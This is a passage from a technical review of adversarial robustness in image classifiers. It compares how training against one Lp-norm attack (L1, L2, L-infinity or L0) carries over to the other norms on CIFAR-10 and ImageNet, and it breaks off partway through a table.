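| Training norm | Test norm | Accuracy | Specialist's accuracy | Retained share | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L2 | 64.9% | 68.7% | 94% | 43% |
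| L-infinity | L2 | 59.7% | 68.7% | 87% | 6% |
| L2 | L-infinity | 27.3% | 48.1% | 57% | 29% |
| L1 | L-infinity | 22.1% | 48.1% | 46% | 12% |
| L2 | L1 | 25.3% | 59.5% | 43% | 4% |
| L-infinity | L1 | 6.3% | 59.5% | 11% | 0.3% |

The last two columns measure different things, so only the order of their rows can be compared. That order is the same in both columns if the row for L-infinity training and L2 attacks is left out. The 46% and 43% shares are too close to rank with confidence, because the L2-trained network's accuracy in L1 had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across runs. On a wider network, the six shares kept the same order, but these two were practically equal at 59%.

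Containment predicts transfer much less well on MNIST, so the agreement on CIFAR-10 is not a general rule. With budgets of 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1, robustness within the L2 budget guarantees robustness to 24% of the L-infinity budget and 20% of the L1 budget. Despite these similar guarantees, the L2-trained network withstood almost no L-infinity attacks but kept most of the L1-trained network's accuracy under L1 attacks.

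The strong transfer from L-infinity to L2 was also missing on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the result holds across separate training runs. Engstrom and colleagues' two ResNet-50s, which Croce and Hein tested in the same way, have a retained share of 84% from L-infinity to L2 and 58% from L2 to L-infinity.

### Where the attacks land

Robustness may transfer poorly because attacks in the two norms produce different perturbations. In their work on provable robustness, Croce and Hein found no overlap between L1 and L-infinity attacks, and they also compared both with L2 attacks. The table gives the share of adversarial examples from each PGD attack that also fell within the budget of another norm. The attacks targeted an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with small budgets of 2/255 in L-infinity, 0.1 in L2 and 2 in L1.

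| Attack | Within the L-infinity budget | Within the L2 budget | Within the L1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | – | 0% | 0% |
| L2 | 16% | – | 0% |
| L1 | 0% | 0% | – |

The zeros in the L-infinity row are almost inevitable because PGD in L-infinity moves nearly every value as far as the budget allows. If all 3,072 values move by 2/255, the perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.43 and an L1 norm of 24, both far beyond the budgets for those norms.

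The L1 row is more informative. An L1 perturbation of size 2 stays within the L-infinity budget if the attack spreads it evenly over at least 255 values. Croce and Hein note that most of the L1 ball's volume lies inside the L-infinity ball. All the successful L1 attacks were in the small remainder, where at least one value changes by more than 2/255.

This helps explain why L-infinity training protects poorly against L1 attacks, and vice versa. Croce and Hein give the same reason in their fine-tuning paper, where they describe L2 as an intermediate case.

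But overlap alone cannot explain the retained shares. None of the L2 attacks fell within the L1 budget either, yet L1 training retains 94% of the specialist's accuracy in L2. L1 and L-infinity also had no overlap in either direction, but the retained share is 46% from L1 to L-infinity and only 11% from L-infinity to L1.

How far an attack exceeds the training budget may matter more than whether it exceeds it. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, an L2 attack can have at most 2.3 times the L1 size that L1 training covers. An L-infinity attack can have up to eight times that size, and PGD gets close to this maximum. An L1 attack can change a single value by 1, which is 32 times the change that L-infinity training covers. The three shares, 94%, 46% and 11%, fall as these ratios rise. This pattern is suggestive, but it does not show that the ratios cause the differences, and the overlap counts come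 from an undefended network at smaller budgets.

### Why L-infinity training carries over to L2

L-infinity training guarantees robustness only up to 6% of the L2 budget but retains 87% of the L2 specialist's accuracy. Given the MNIST results, gradient masking is an obvious possible explanation, and Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests did not include a gradient-free attack to check for it.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, tested a ResNet-18 with the full AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. The network had standard adversarial training, apparently in L-infinity. Its L-infinity accuracy was 48.3% under 20-step PGD and 44.4% under AutoAttack. Its L2 accuracy, at a budget of 128/255 (about 0.5), was 61.1% under PGD and 57.0% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore lowered accuracy by only about four points in each norm, whereas on MNIST, L2 accuracy fell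 from 78% under PGD to 11% under all attacks combined. Masking like that seen on MNIST is therefore very unlikely here.

Proofs of robustness give independent evidence because they don't depend on the strength of an attack. Croce and Hein studied a small CIFAR-10 network that Wong and Kolter's method had trained to be provably robust in L-infinity. They proved that 52.0% of test images were robust to every L-infinity perturbation up to 2/255, and 33.9% to every L2 perturbation up to 0.1. Guaranteeing that L2 radius by containment would require L-infinity robustness at 25.5/255. At least some L-infinity-trained networks are therefore robust in L2 well beyond the radius that containment guarantees.

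The guarantee is so small because an L2 attacker could put the whole change on one value. But an L2 attack follows the gradient, so it usually changes many values. If it spread the change evenly over the image, each value would move by only 2.3/255, well within the 8/255 used in training. In practice, 16% of L2 attacks stayed entirely within the L-infinity budget, which suggests that real perturbations fall between these extremes.

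For a linear classifier with weights w, the dual norm makes this exact. Robustness to an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 ensures robustness to an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5 whenever

(8/255) · ‖w‖₁ ≥ 0.5 · ‖w‖₂.

If k weights have equal size and the rest are zero, ‖w‖₁ is √k times ‖w‖₂, and the condition holds from about 254 weights upwards. That is only 8% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image. The corresponding condition for an L1 attack with a budget of 12 is

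(8/255) · ‖w‖₁ ≥ 12 · ‖w‖∞,

so the absolute weights must add up to at least 383 times the largest one. A single very large weight can break this condition while barely affecting the one for L2. L-infinity training could therefore carry over well to L2 and badly to L1 if a network's gradients were broad but had a few high peaks. For deep networks this is a conjecture, because their gradients differ between images and change during an attack.

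The usual L2 budget is also mild. All three networks in Croce and Hein's table, even the one trained on L-infinity, are more accurate under the L2 attack than under the L-infinity attack. Croce and Hein also trained a network on whichever of the three attacks raised the loss most for each image, and this was almost never the L2 attack. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst networks is nine points in L2, 26 in L-infinity and 53 in L1. A larger L2 budget might widen the L2 gap and lower the 87%, but the table doesn't show by how much.

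The specialists' accuracies suggest that 8/255 in L-infinity is the hardest of the three tests, followed by 12 in L1. L1 seemed hardest in Kang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, but their L1-trained networks were trained against the weak Frank-Wolfe attack.

### Robustness between the two extremes

Croce and Hein have a geometric argument for why L2 robustness can exceed what containment gives. It concerns a classifier that is robust in both an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball. At the usual budgets, the largest L2 ball inside the two combined has a radius of 0.22. If the classifier is linear, however, it is also robust throughout their convex hull, which adds every point on a straight line between a point in one ball and a point in the other. A linear classifier's decision boundary is flat, so it cannot enter the hull without also cutting into one of the balls. The largest L2 ball inside the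 hull has radius

ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. This is close to √(ε₁ · ε∞), or about 0.61 at the usual budgets, which is enough to cover the L2 budget of 0.5.

Two experiments suggest that the hull argument holds approximately for deep networks. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on L1 and L-infinity attacks alone kept 66.4% accuracy against L2 attacks, only 2.3 points below the L2 specialist. Croce and Hein also fine-tuned an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 with several pairs of L-infinity and L1 budgets, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The L2 radius guaranteed by containment varied from 0.13 to 0.44 across these pairs, while the radius from the hull stayed at about 0.6. The fine-tuned networks had similar L2 robustness, as expected from the hull argument, although they all started from a network that already had considerable L2 robustness.

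The argument explains less about a network trained only on L-infinity, because such a network has little L1 robustness. With an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the hull reaches an L2 radius of 0.5 only if the L1 radius is about 8. Engstrom and colleagues' L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 kept 16.0% accuracy at that L1 radius and 59.4% at that L2 radius. Even if the network behaved like a linear classifier around each image, the hull could account for at most 16 of those 59 points. The rest must depend on the directions in which the network is vulnerable, as in the linear calculation above.

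### The same comparison at smaller budgets

Three years earlier, Tramèr and Boneh had trained CIFAR-10 networks on L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255 and L1 attacks with a budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. They used a wide ResNet and did not train a network on L2 attacks. They tested L-infinity robustness with PGD alone and L1 robustness with a combination of SLIDE, EAD and the Pointwise Attack. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. For the network in the last row, they trained on whichever of the two attacks was more damaging for each image.

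| Training | Unaltered images | L-infinity, 4/255 | L1, 7.8 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The L1-trained network retains 75% of the specialist's accuracy in L-infinity, and the L-infinity-trained network retains 25% in L1. At the larger budgets, Croce and Hein's networks retained 46% and 11%, respectively. In both pairs, robustness transfers much better from L1 to L-infinity than in the opposite direction, despite different budgets, architectures and attacks.

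The sizes of the shares are harder to compare. Stronger attacks would probably lower the 25%, as L1-AutoAttack did for Engstrom and colleagues' L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. The 75% was measured with PGD, without a gradient-free check. Smaller budgets probably explain part of the better transfer, because the same ResNet-50 retained a much larger share in L1 at a budget of 8 than at 12. A wider network also seems to help. Tramèr and Boneh's results cannot separate these influences.

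Containment does not explain the improvement in transfer from L-infinity to L1. The guaranteed radius is 0.2% of Tramèr and Boneh's L1 budget and 0.3% of Croce and Hein's, yet the retained share is more than twice as high at Tramèr and Boneh's smaller budgets. The ratio of guaranteed radius to budget does not account for how hard the test is in absolute terms.

At still smaller budgets, the retained share becomes misleading. Croce and Hein's provable-robustness paper also tests small adversarially trained networks, at budgets of 2/255, 0.1 and 2. In L2, the L-infinity-trained network kept 66.7% accuracy and the L2-trained one 64.7%, a retained share of 103%. But the undefended network kept 51.1%, a share of 79% without adversarial training. A high share is evidence of transfer only if the undefended network does much worse.

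A network that matched both the L1 and L-infinity specialists could reach a union accuracy of at most 66.2%. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained network came within about five points of that, a far smaller shortfall than on MNIST. It classified all of its training examples correctly under attack, so it failed only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that it memorized more because it could not find features robust to both attacks. The conflict between L1 and L-infinity is thus much milder on CIFAR-10 than in their theoretical task, where no classifier beats chance on average.

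They then attacked this network with mixtures of the two perturbations, such as half the L-infinity budget plus half the L1 budget. These mixtures can reach every point in the convex hull of the two balls. Accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which supports Croce and Hein's assumption that adversarially trained networks behave almost linearly near an image.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

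The tests by Wang and colleagues are only a partial check because they include no L1 attacks and no network trained on L2 alone. Their highest L2 accuracy for a ResNet-18, 65.1%, came from their own method, which trains one copy of the network on L-infinity and another on L2 and periodically averages the weights. Ordinary L-infinity adversarial training reached 57.0%, which is 88% of that and close to the 87% from Croce and Hein's table. The ratio is 79% on a wider network. On CIFAR-100, it is 70% for the ResNet-18 and 80% for the wider network. L-infinity training therefore carries over well to L2, though the amount varies with the dataset and architecture.

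Differences of a few points between papers mean little, because the training set-up can matter more. Wang and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-18 with Croce and Hein's method of alternating between L1 and L-infinity attacks. It reached 35.0% in L-infinity and 55.7% in L2, compared with 43.0% and 66.4% in Croce and Hein's experiments. AutoAttack is a somewhat stronger test than the two Auto-PGD attacks, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of eight and eleven points. Wang and colleagues use "union robustness" to mean the average of the L-infinity and L2 accuracies, so it is not comparable with the union accuracies above.

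A broader study, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), considers 21 attacks. Three use Lp norms, one uses a measure of perceived visual change, and 17 apply distortions such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. The researchers started from Croce and Hein's L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it on one type of attack after another, for three epochs each. They recorded in a matrix how each round changed robust accuracy against the attacks.

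The matrix is not symmetric. Training on Lp attacks improved robustness to most of the distortions, but training on most of the distortions reduced Lp robustness. The changes in the matrix sum to −0.355, so the losses slightly outweighed the gains, even though the sum includes each attack's effect on robustness to itself. Fine-tuning on one pixel-based distortion even reduced robustness to that distortion.

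In these results, as in the CIFAR-10 table, transfer in one direction does little to predict transfer in the other. But this network was already robust in L-infinity before the first round, so an entry for L1 training measures how fine-tuning on L1 changed that robustness, whereas Croce and Hein's table measures what L1 training achieves from scratch. An entry may also depend on the attacks used in earlier rounds. The negative total combines Lp attacks with many kinds of distortion, so it does not show whether the three norms conflict with one another.

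## Attacks that change only a few pixels

L-infinity adversarial training uses small changes to every value in an image, while an L0 attack changes only a few pixels, each by any amount. L1 attacks are closer to L0 attacks than to L-infinity attacks because a few large changes use up the whole L1 budget. L1 training should therefore protect against L0 attacks better than L2 or L-infinity training does, and on CIFAR-10 it usually does.

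### Pixels, colour values and the link to L1

A pixel in a colour image has three values, so an L0 budget can count either pixels or values. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) counts a pixel as changed if any of its values changes, so a budget of 20 pixels allows changes to 60 values. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) gives a training budget of 360 values, equivalent to 120 pixels.

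With an L1 budget of 12, an attacker can flip four colour pixels from black to white, since each flip changes three values by 1. L1 training at that budget therefore covers every change to four pixels. L2 training at 0.5 and L-infinity training at 8/255 don't cover every change to even one pixel, because a single value can change by up to 1, which exceeds both budgets.

But an L1 attack need not resemble an L0 attack. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three L1 attacks on undefended networks and limited how much the attacks could change any one value. The L1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. With caps of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success. At a cap of 32/255, using the full budget of 4 requires changing at least 32 values.

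The effect of a cap varied more on adversarially trained networks. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that L1-APGD generally changes more values on these networks than on normally trained ones, so L1 training can expose a network to fairly dense perturbations as well as sparse ones.

### Scattered pixels, patches and frames

In their fine-tuning paper, Croce and Hein tested single-norm training against three sparse attacks, using a WideResNet-28-10, which is larger than ResNet-18. The L0 attack can change up to 18 pixels and uses the random search from *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) with 10,000 queries to the network. The patch attack changes a 5 × 5 square anywhere in the image, and the frame attack changes a border one pixel wide. Both use PGD with ten random restarts of 100 steps. The table gives robust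 accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Pixels | Undefended | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained | L1-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 18 | 0.1% | 7.3% | 13.2% | 40.9% |
| Patch | 25 | 8.1% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 41.3% |
| Frame | 124 | 2.6% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 21.1% |

L1 training does best by far against scattered pixels and patches, but L-infinity training does best against frames. The number of pixels each attack changes may explain part of this difference. The next table shows how many times larger than the training budget each attack can be if every value it changes moves through the full range.

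| Attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 32 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Patch | 32 | 17 | 6.3 |
| Frame | 32 | 39 | 31 |

Scattered pixels and patches exceed the L1 budget by a much smaller factor than the L2 and L-infinity budgets. A frame exceeds the L2 budget by the largest factor and the other two by about the same factor, and the L2-trained network has the lowest accuracy of the three against frames. But these ratios can't explain why the L-infinity-trained network does so much better against frames than against scattered pixels, since both attacks exceed its budget by a factor of 32.

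Location probably matters too. An L0 attacker can search the whole image for the 18 most damaging pixels, whereas a frame attacker has to use the border, which often shows only background. Croce and Hein's tests don't separate the effect of location from the effect of pixel count.

An attack confined to a small part of the image can still make a far larger total change than L1 training covers, so not every localized attack should be treated as a kind of L1 attack. L1 training helped against a 25-pixel patch, but the result for a much larger patch might be closer to the result for the frame.

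L-infinity training's lead against frames is only five points, and it was measured with a gradient attack. Gradient masking could have inflated it, since L-infinity-trained networks show signs of masking under L0 attacks. The random search in *Sparse-RS* can also produce frames, so researchers could use it to check for this without gradients. Croce and Hein also tested a network trained on whichever of the L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks raised the loss most. It kept 32.7% accuracy against frames, more than any of the single-norm networks.

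### How L0 attacks choose their pixels

The set of allowed L0 perturbations is not convex, which makes it awkward for gradient attacks. If the limit is 20 pixels, averaging two perturbations that each change 20 pixels, with no pixels in common, gives one that changes 40 and exceeds the limit. PGD₀, an early L0 attack, takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects the result back to the allowed number of pixels. According to Zhong and Liu, it easily gets trapped in poor local maxima.

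Sparse-RS does not use gradients. At each step, it swaps some of the changed pixels for others chosen at random and randomly sets each value of the new pixels to 0 or 1. It keeps the swap only if it brings the network closer to misclassifying the image. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. Croce and colleagues reported that it beat all earlier L0 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including those with full access to the network.

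Sparse-PGD separates the choice of pixels from the size of the changes. It writes the perturbation as

δ = p ⊙ m,

where p holds a proposed change for every value, m is a mask with a 1 for each selected pixel and a 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The attack updates p with the sign of the gradient, as in L-infinity PGD, but only the valid pixel range limits the changes. A gradient can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones gradually, so the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel. It updates the scores by gradient ascent and selects the pixels with the highest ones. If the selection stays the same for three steps without success, it draws new random scores.

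Zhong and Liu added these parts one at a time and attacked an L1-trained network with a budget of 20 pixels. PGD₀ without restarts left 49.4% accuracy. Separating p from m weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores then lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and adding random restarts of the scores lowered it to 18.1%.

Sparse-PGD has two versions. The projected version updates p only at the selected pixels, while the unprojected version updates it at every pixel. Sparse-AutoAttack combines both versions with Sparse-RS and runs each for 10,000 steps.

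*σ-zero* (2024) looks for the smallest number of changes that fools the network, instead of working within a fixed budget. It replaces the count of changed values with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.001, for example, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. Unlike the true count, this sum varies smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it. The attack works on fooling the network until it succeeds, then on reducing the count. In this form it counts colour values, not pixels.

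### What the attacks found on each kind of network

Zhong and Liu compared L0 attacks on public networks trained in different norms. The table below gives the networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change up to 20 pixels. The L-infinity-trained and L2-trained networks are both ResNet-18s and share a training method. The other two are PreAct ResNet-18s, a close variant.

| Attack | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained | L1-trained | L0-trained |
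|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 21.4% | 17.2% | 39.8% | 86.1% |
| Sparse-RS | 8.5% | 10.5% | 25.0% | 61.8% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 9.1% | 6.3% | 17.9% | 84.6% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 14.6% | 5.8% | 18.8% | 81.7% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 6.7% | 4.9% | 16.9% | 61.7% |

Sparse-RS is the strongest single attack on the L-infinity-trained and L0-trained networks, which suggests gradient masking. Sparse-PGD is stronger on the L2-trained and L1-trained networks. Testing with Sparse-RS alone therefore overstates the percentage-point benefit of L1 training and can make L2 training look better than L-infinity training when it is slightly worse. Croce and Hein used only Sparse-RS for their L0 test, so a stronger attack would probably lower the 40.9% for their L1-trained network, but it would be unlikely to remove that network's lead of more than 30 points over L-infinity training.

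σ-zero is a weaker test than sparse-AutoAttack at a fixed budget. On CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) found that σ-zero and PGD₀ left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images correctly classified as sparse-AutoAttack did.

The advantage of each training norm also depends on how many pixels the attack changes. The next table gives the range of robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack for the networks Zhong and Liu tested, except those trained on PGD₀. The L0 rows use a separate network for each budget.

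| Training | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity (four networks) | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2 (four networks) | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1 (two networks) | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| L0, standard | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| L0, TRADES | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

L-infinity training gives some L0 robustness on CIFAR-10, unlike on MNIST, where it made the network easier to fool by changing a few pixels. Little of that robustness remains when the attack can change 20 pixels. At 10 pixels, the best L2-trained networks are nearly as robust as the L1-trained ones, but the L2-trained networks are larger.

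Transfer from L1 to L0 depends heavily on which L0-trained network serves as the specialist. Compared with standard L0 training, the L1-trained networks have a retained share of 75% to 80% at 10 pixels and about 46% at 20. The shares fall to 60–64% and 27% when the specialist is trained with TRADES, a loss that also penalizes differences between the network's predictions on the original and attacked images.

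### Training on L0 attacks

L0 training, like L1 training, started unsuccessfully. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) trained networks on PGD₀ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the L0-trained network was more than three times as resistant to L0 attacks as any other network, including those trained on L-infinity and L2. On MNIST, L2 and L0 training gave the best results.

Stronger attacks overturned the CIFAR-10 result. Zhong and Liu trained two networks on PGD₀ with the same settings. At 20 pixels, the networks kept 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy under PGD₀ but only 2.4% and 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack, less than any L-infinity-trained network kept.

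Training on 20 steps of Sparse-PGD worked much better, but it needed a larger budget in training than in testing. With a budget of 20 pixels in both, the TRADES network's accuracy was only 34.0%. It rose to 61.7% with a training budget of 120 pixels and fell to 55.5% with 200. Choosing at random between the two versions of Sparse-PGD for each batch also helped. Training on only one of them gave about 40% accuracy.

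The L0-trained networks still have a masking problem. Under Sparse-PGD alone, the TRADES network appears to keep more than 80% accuracy at 20 pixels, about 20 points more than under Sparse-RS. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* traced this to misleading gradients. On these networks, the pixels that the gradient ranked as most damaging tended to be less damaging than the others. Sparse-PGD accepts every step, whereas Sparse-RS rejects steps that don't help.

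A simplified calculation in the same paper shows how much rejecting unhelpful steps matters. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, who can change 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be useful. A search that gets no information from the gradient and accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. If the same search keeps only improvements, it needs about 300 steps.

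The paper's own attack uses the gradient to choose candidate pixels and the loss to decide whether to keep them. It was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in 8 of 18 tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so some published L0 accuracies are still too high.

Faster L0 training is difficult for a related reason. Zhong and colleagues found that standard training on one-step Sparse-PGD left 0.0% accuracy at 20 pixels. The one-step attack perturbed the wrong pixels, whereas catastrophic overfitting in L-infinity training comes from perturbations of the wrong size. Scaling down the one-step perturbations did not reveal the weakness, as accuracy stayed above 69% at every scale for a network that misclassified every image under sparse-AutoAttack.

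L0 training is also unstable because two L0 perturbations may have no pixels in common. A small update to the weights can move the worst attack to a different part of the image, which abruptly changes the gradient used for training. Zhong and colleagues reduced this effect with a loss that combines original and attacked images, and with soft labels, which assign some probability to the other classes. Their one-step method reached 63.0% at 20 pixels in 50 minutes, while the best 20-step training reached 65.5% but took more than five hours.

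### How L0 training carries over

Zhong and Liu also tested their L0-trained networks on changes confined to rows or patches. On CIFAR-10, they compared the TRADES network trained on scattered pixels with networks trained on the shape being tested. The row figures are for projected Sparse-PGD, the strongest single attack on both networks, and the patch figures are for sparse-AutoAttack.

| Attack | Pixels | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on this shape |
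|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 32 | 54.6% | 77.3% |
| Two 3 × 3 patches | up to 18 | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| One 5 × 5 patch | 25 | 26.7% | 55.9% |

All of these attacks are within the 120-pixel budget used in training, so a network robust to every attack within that budget would have resisted them. Training on scattered pixels probably produces few compact patches, so the network gets little training against them. The gap was even larger on ImageNet-100, where a network with standard L0 training kept 61.2% accuracy against 200 scattered pixels but only 14.6% against a 14 × 14 patch (196 pixels).

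L0 training may not even beat L1 training against patches. When Zhong and Liu ran an earlier patch attack with 5 × 5 patches, the L0-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 35.0% accuracy. Croce and Hein's L1-trained network kept 41.3% under the same attack. But the architectures differed, and Zhong and Liu's test seems to have been harsher, since it left an undefended network with 2.3% accuracy, compared with 8.1% in Croce and Hein's test.

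Zhong and Liu did not test their L0-trained networks against L1, L2 or L-infinity attacks. Robustness within an L0 budget doesn't guarantee robustness in these norms, because a tiny change to every pixel exceeds any L0 budget smaller than the whole image. The 120-pixel training budget includes every L1 perturbation that changes at most 120 pixels, so some robustness to sparse L1 attacks seems likely, but an L1 attacker could spread the same budget over more pixels. L-infinity attacks change nearly every pixel, so L0 training would probably help least against them.

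## Full-size ImageNet: what dataset and architecture change

On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training retains 87% of an L2-trained network's accuracy against L2 attacks. On full ImageNet, ResNets trained in L-infinity retain less than half. Transformers trained in the same norm do much better on the same images at the same budgets.

The figures come from Croce and Hein's fine-tuning paper. They took five networks that other groups had trained and attacked them with the two versions of Auto-PGD. Three are ResNet-50s, which use convolutions. The other two, DeiT-S and XCiT-S, are vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of patches and combine information across the patches mainly through attention. The table gives accuracy before any fine-tuning.

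| Network | Training | Unaltered images | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | L-infinity | 62.9% | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, Bai and colleagues | L-infinity | 68.2% | 36.7% | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-S, Bai and colleagues | L-infinity | 66.4% | 35.6% | 40.1% | 3.1% |
| XCiT-S, Debenedetti | L-infinity | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% |
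| ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | L2 | 58.7% | 25.0% | 40.5% | 14.0% |

On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues' L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 has a retained share of 44% in L2, and their L2-trained ResNet-50 has a retained share of 84% in L-infinity. Their CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s had shares of 84% for the L-infinity-trained network and 58% for the L2-trained one, so the better direction of transfer is reversed. Part of the reversal comes from the ImageNet L2 network's training budget of 3, which is 1.5 times the test budget.

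Networks trained against L-infinity attacks have almost no L1 robustness, whatever their architecture. The L2-trained network has 14.0% robust accuracy against L1 attacks, but there was no network trained from scratch on L1 attacks to compare it with. One epoch of L1 fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 28.7%, which suggests that L2 training alone gives about half the L1 robustness that L1 training would.

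### Guaranteed radii at ImageNet budgets

With 150,528 values per image, containment guarantees the following radii, with their share of the tested budget in brackets.

| Training | L-infinity (tested: 4/255) | L2 (tested: 2) | L1 (tested: 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 4/255 (all) | 0.016 (0.8%) | 0.016 (0.006%) |
| L2, 2 | 1.3/255 (33%) | 2 (all) | 2 (0.8%) |
| L2, 3 | 2.0/255 (49%) | 3 (all) | 3 (1.2%) |
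| L1, 255 | 0.4/255 (11%) | 0.66 (33%) | 255 (all) |

For a model trained against L-infinity attacks and tested against L2 attacks, the guarantee covers 0.8% of the L2 test budget on ImageNet, compared with 6% on CIFAR-10. The percentage is lower only because the L-infinity training budget is half as large and the L2 test budget is four times as large. The larger image size does not affect it.

Image size could still matter beyond the guaranteed radius. If an L2 attacker spreads a budget of 2 evenly over k values, the perturbation stays inside the L-infinity ball once k reaches (2 ÷ 4/255)², or about 16,300. The corresponding number on CIFAR-10 was 254. The ImageNet number is 64 times larger, but as a share of the image it rises only from 8% to 11%. The L2 attack would therefore be almost equally hard to resist on both datasets for a network whose sensitivity spreads over a fixed share of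 the image, but far harder on ImageNet for one whose sensitivity is confined to a fixed number of values. Croce and Hein did not measure which case better describes ResNets.

### The transformers as a counterexample

DeiT-S and XCiT-S keep more than twice as much accuracy in L2 as the ResNets do, at the same image size and budgets. High-dimensional input alone therefore does not produce weak transfer.

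The table has no L2-trained transformer, so the exact retained share can't be calculated. The nearest substitute is the same network after one epoch of L2 fine-tuning, which brought DeiT-S to 46.1% and XCiT-S to 51.4%. Relative to those figures, the L-infinity-trained transformers retain 87% and 88%, almost the same as the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50, measured in the same way, retains 43%.

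Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the transformers' lead. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested what appear to be the same networks on 5,000 images with the full AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Under L2 attacks, Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 18.2% accuracy, their transformer 41.4%, and XCiT-S 46.2%.

Image size can also be varied for a single network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists results for a large convolutional network from Singh and colleagues' work. The network was trained at 224 × 224 and tested both at that size and at 320 × 320, which doubles the number of values. With the L2 budget fixed at 2, accuracy rose from 47.0% at the smaller size to 56.2% at the larger. It rose from 22.2% to 33.8% with the L1 budget fixed at 75, and by less than two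 points in L-infinity.

A fixed L2 budget is a milder test on a larger image because it is spread over more pixel values. Singh and colleagues therefore also tested with an L2 budget that grew in proportion to the image's side length. The gains in L2 then became marginal, but their best networks stayed about as robust at much higher resolutions. Neither budget shows larger images reducing L2 robustness. However, enlarging a photograph adds no detail, so these tests do not reproduce the step from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

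### The first few layers

If image size is not the cause, the architecture is an obvious candidate. To examine it, Singh and colleagues trained networks in L-infinity at 4/255 and tested them in all three norms. Their L1 budget was 75, well below Croce and Hein's 255. XCiT-S has 22.7% accuracy at 75 and 2.7% at 255, so L1 figures from the two papers are not comparable.

They compared three small architectures with 22 to 29 million weights. ViT-S is a plain transformer. ConvNeXt-T is a modernised ResNet that uses convolutions throughout and shrinks the image in stages. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S is a hybrid that handles patches as a transformer does but uses convolutions in place of attention.

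They also varied the stem, the layers that first convert pixels into internal features. A patch stem cuts the image into non-overlapping squares and converts each one in a single step. The squares are 16 pixels wide in ViT-S and the isotropic network, and 4 pixels wide in ConvNeXt-T. A convolutional stem reaches the same output size gradually, through two or four layers of overlapping 3 × 3 filters. Replacing the patch stem with a convolutional stem increases the number of weights in ConvNeXt-T by only 0.1%.

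The basic recipe in the table trains from random weights for 50 epochs, with random cropping as the only augmentation (random alteration of the training images). The full recipe starts from a network already trained on unaltered images, adds much heavier augmentation, such as blending pairs of images, and trains for 300 epochs.

| Network | Stem | Basic: L-infinity | Basic: L2 | Basic: L1 | Full: L-infinity | Full: L2 | Full: L1 |
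|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
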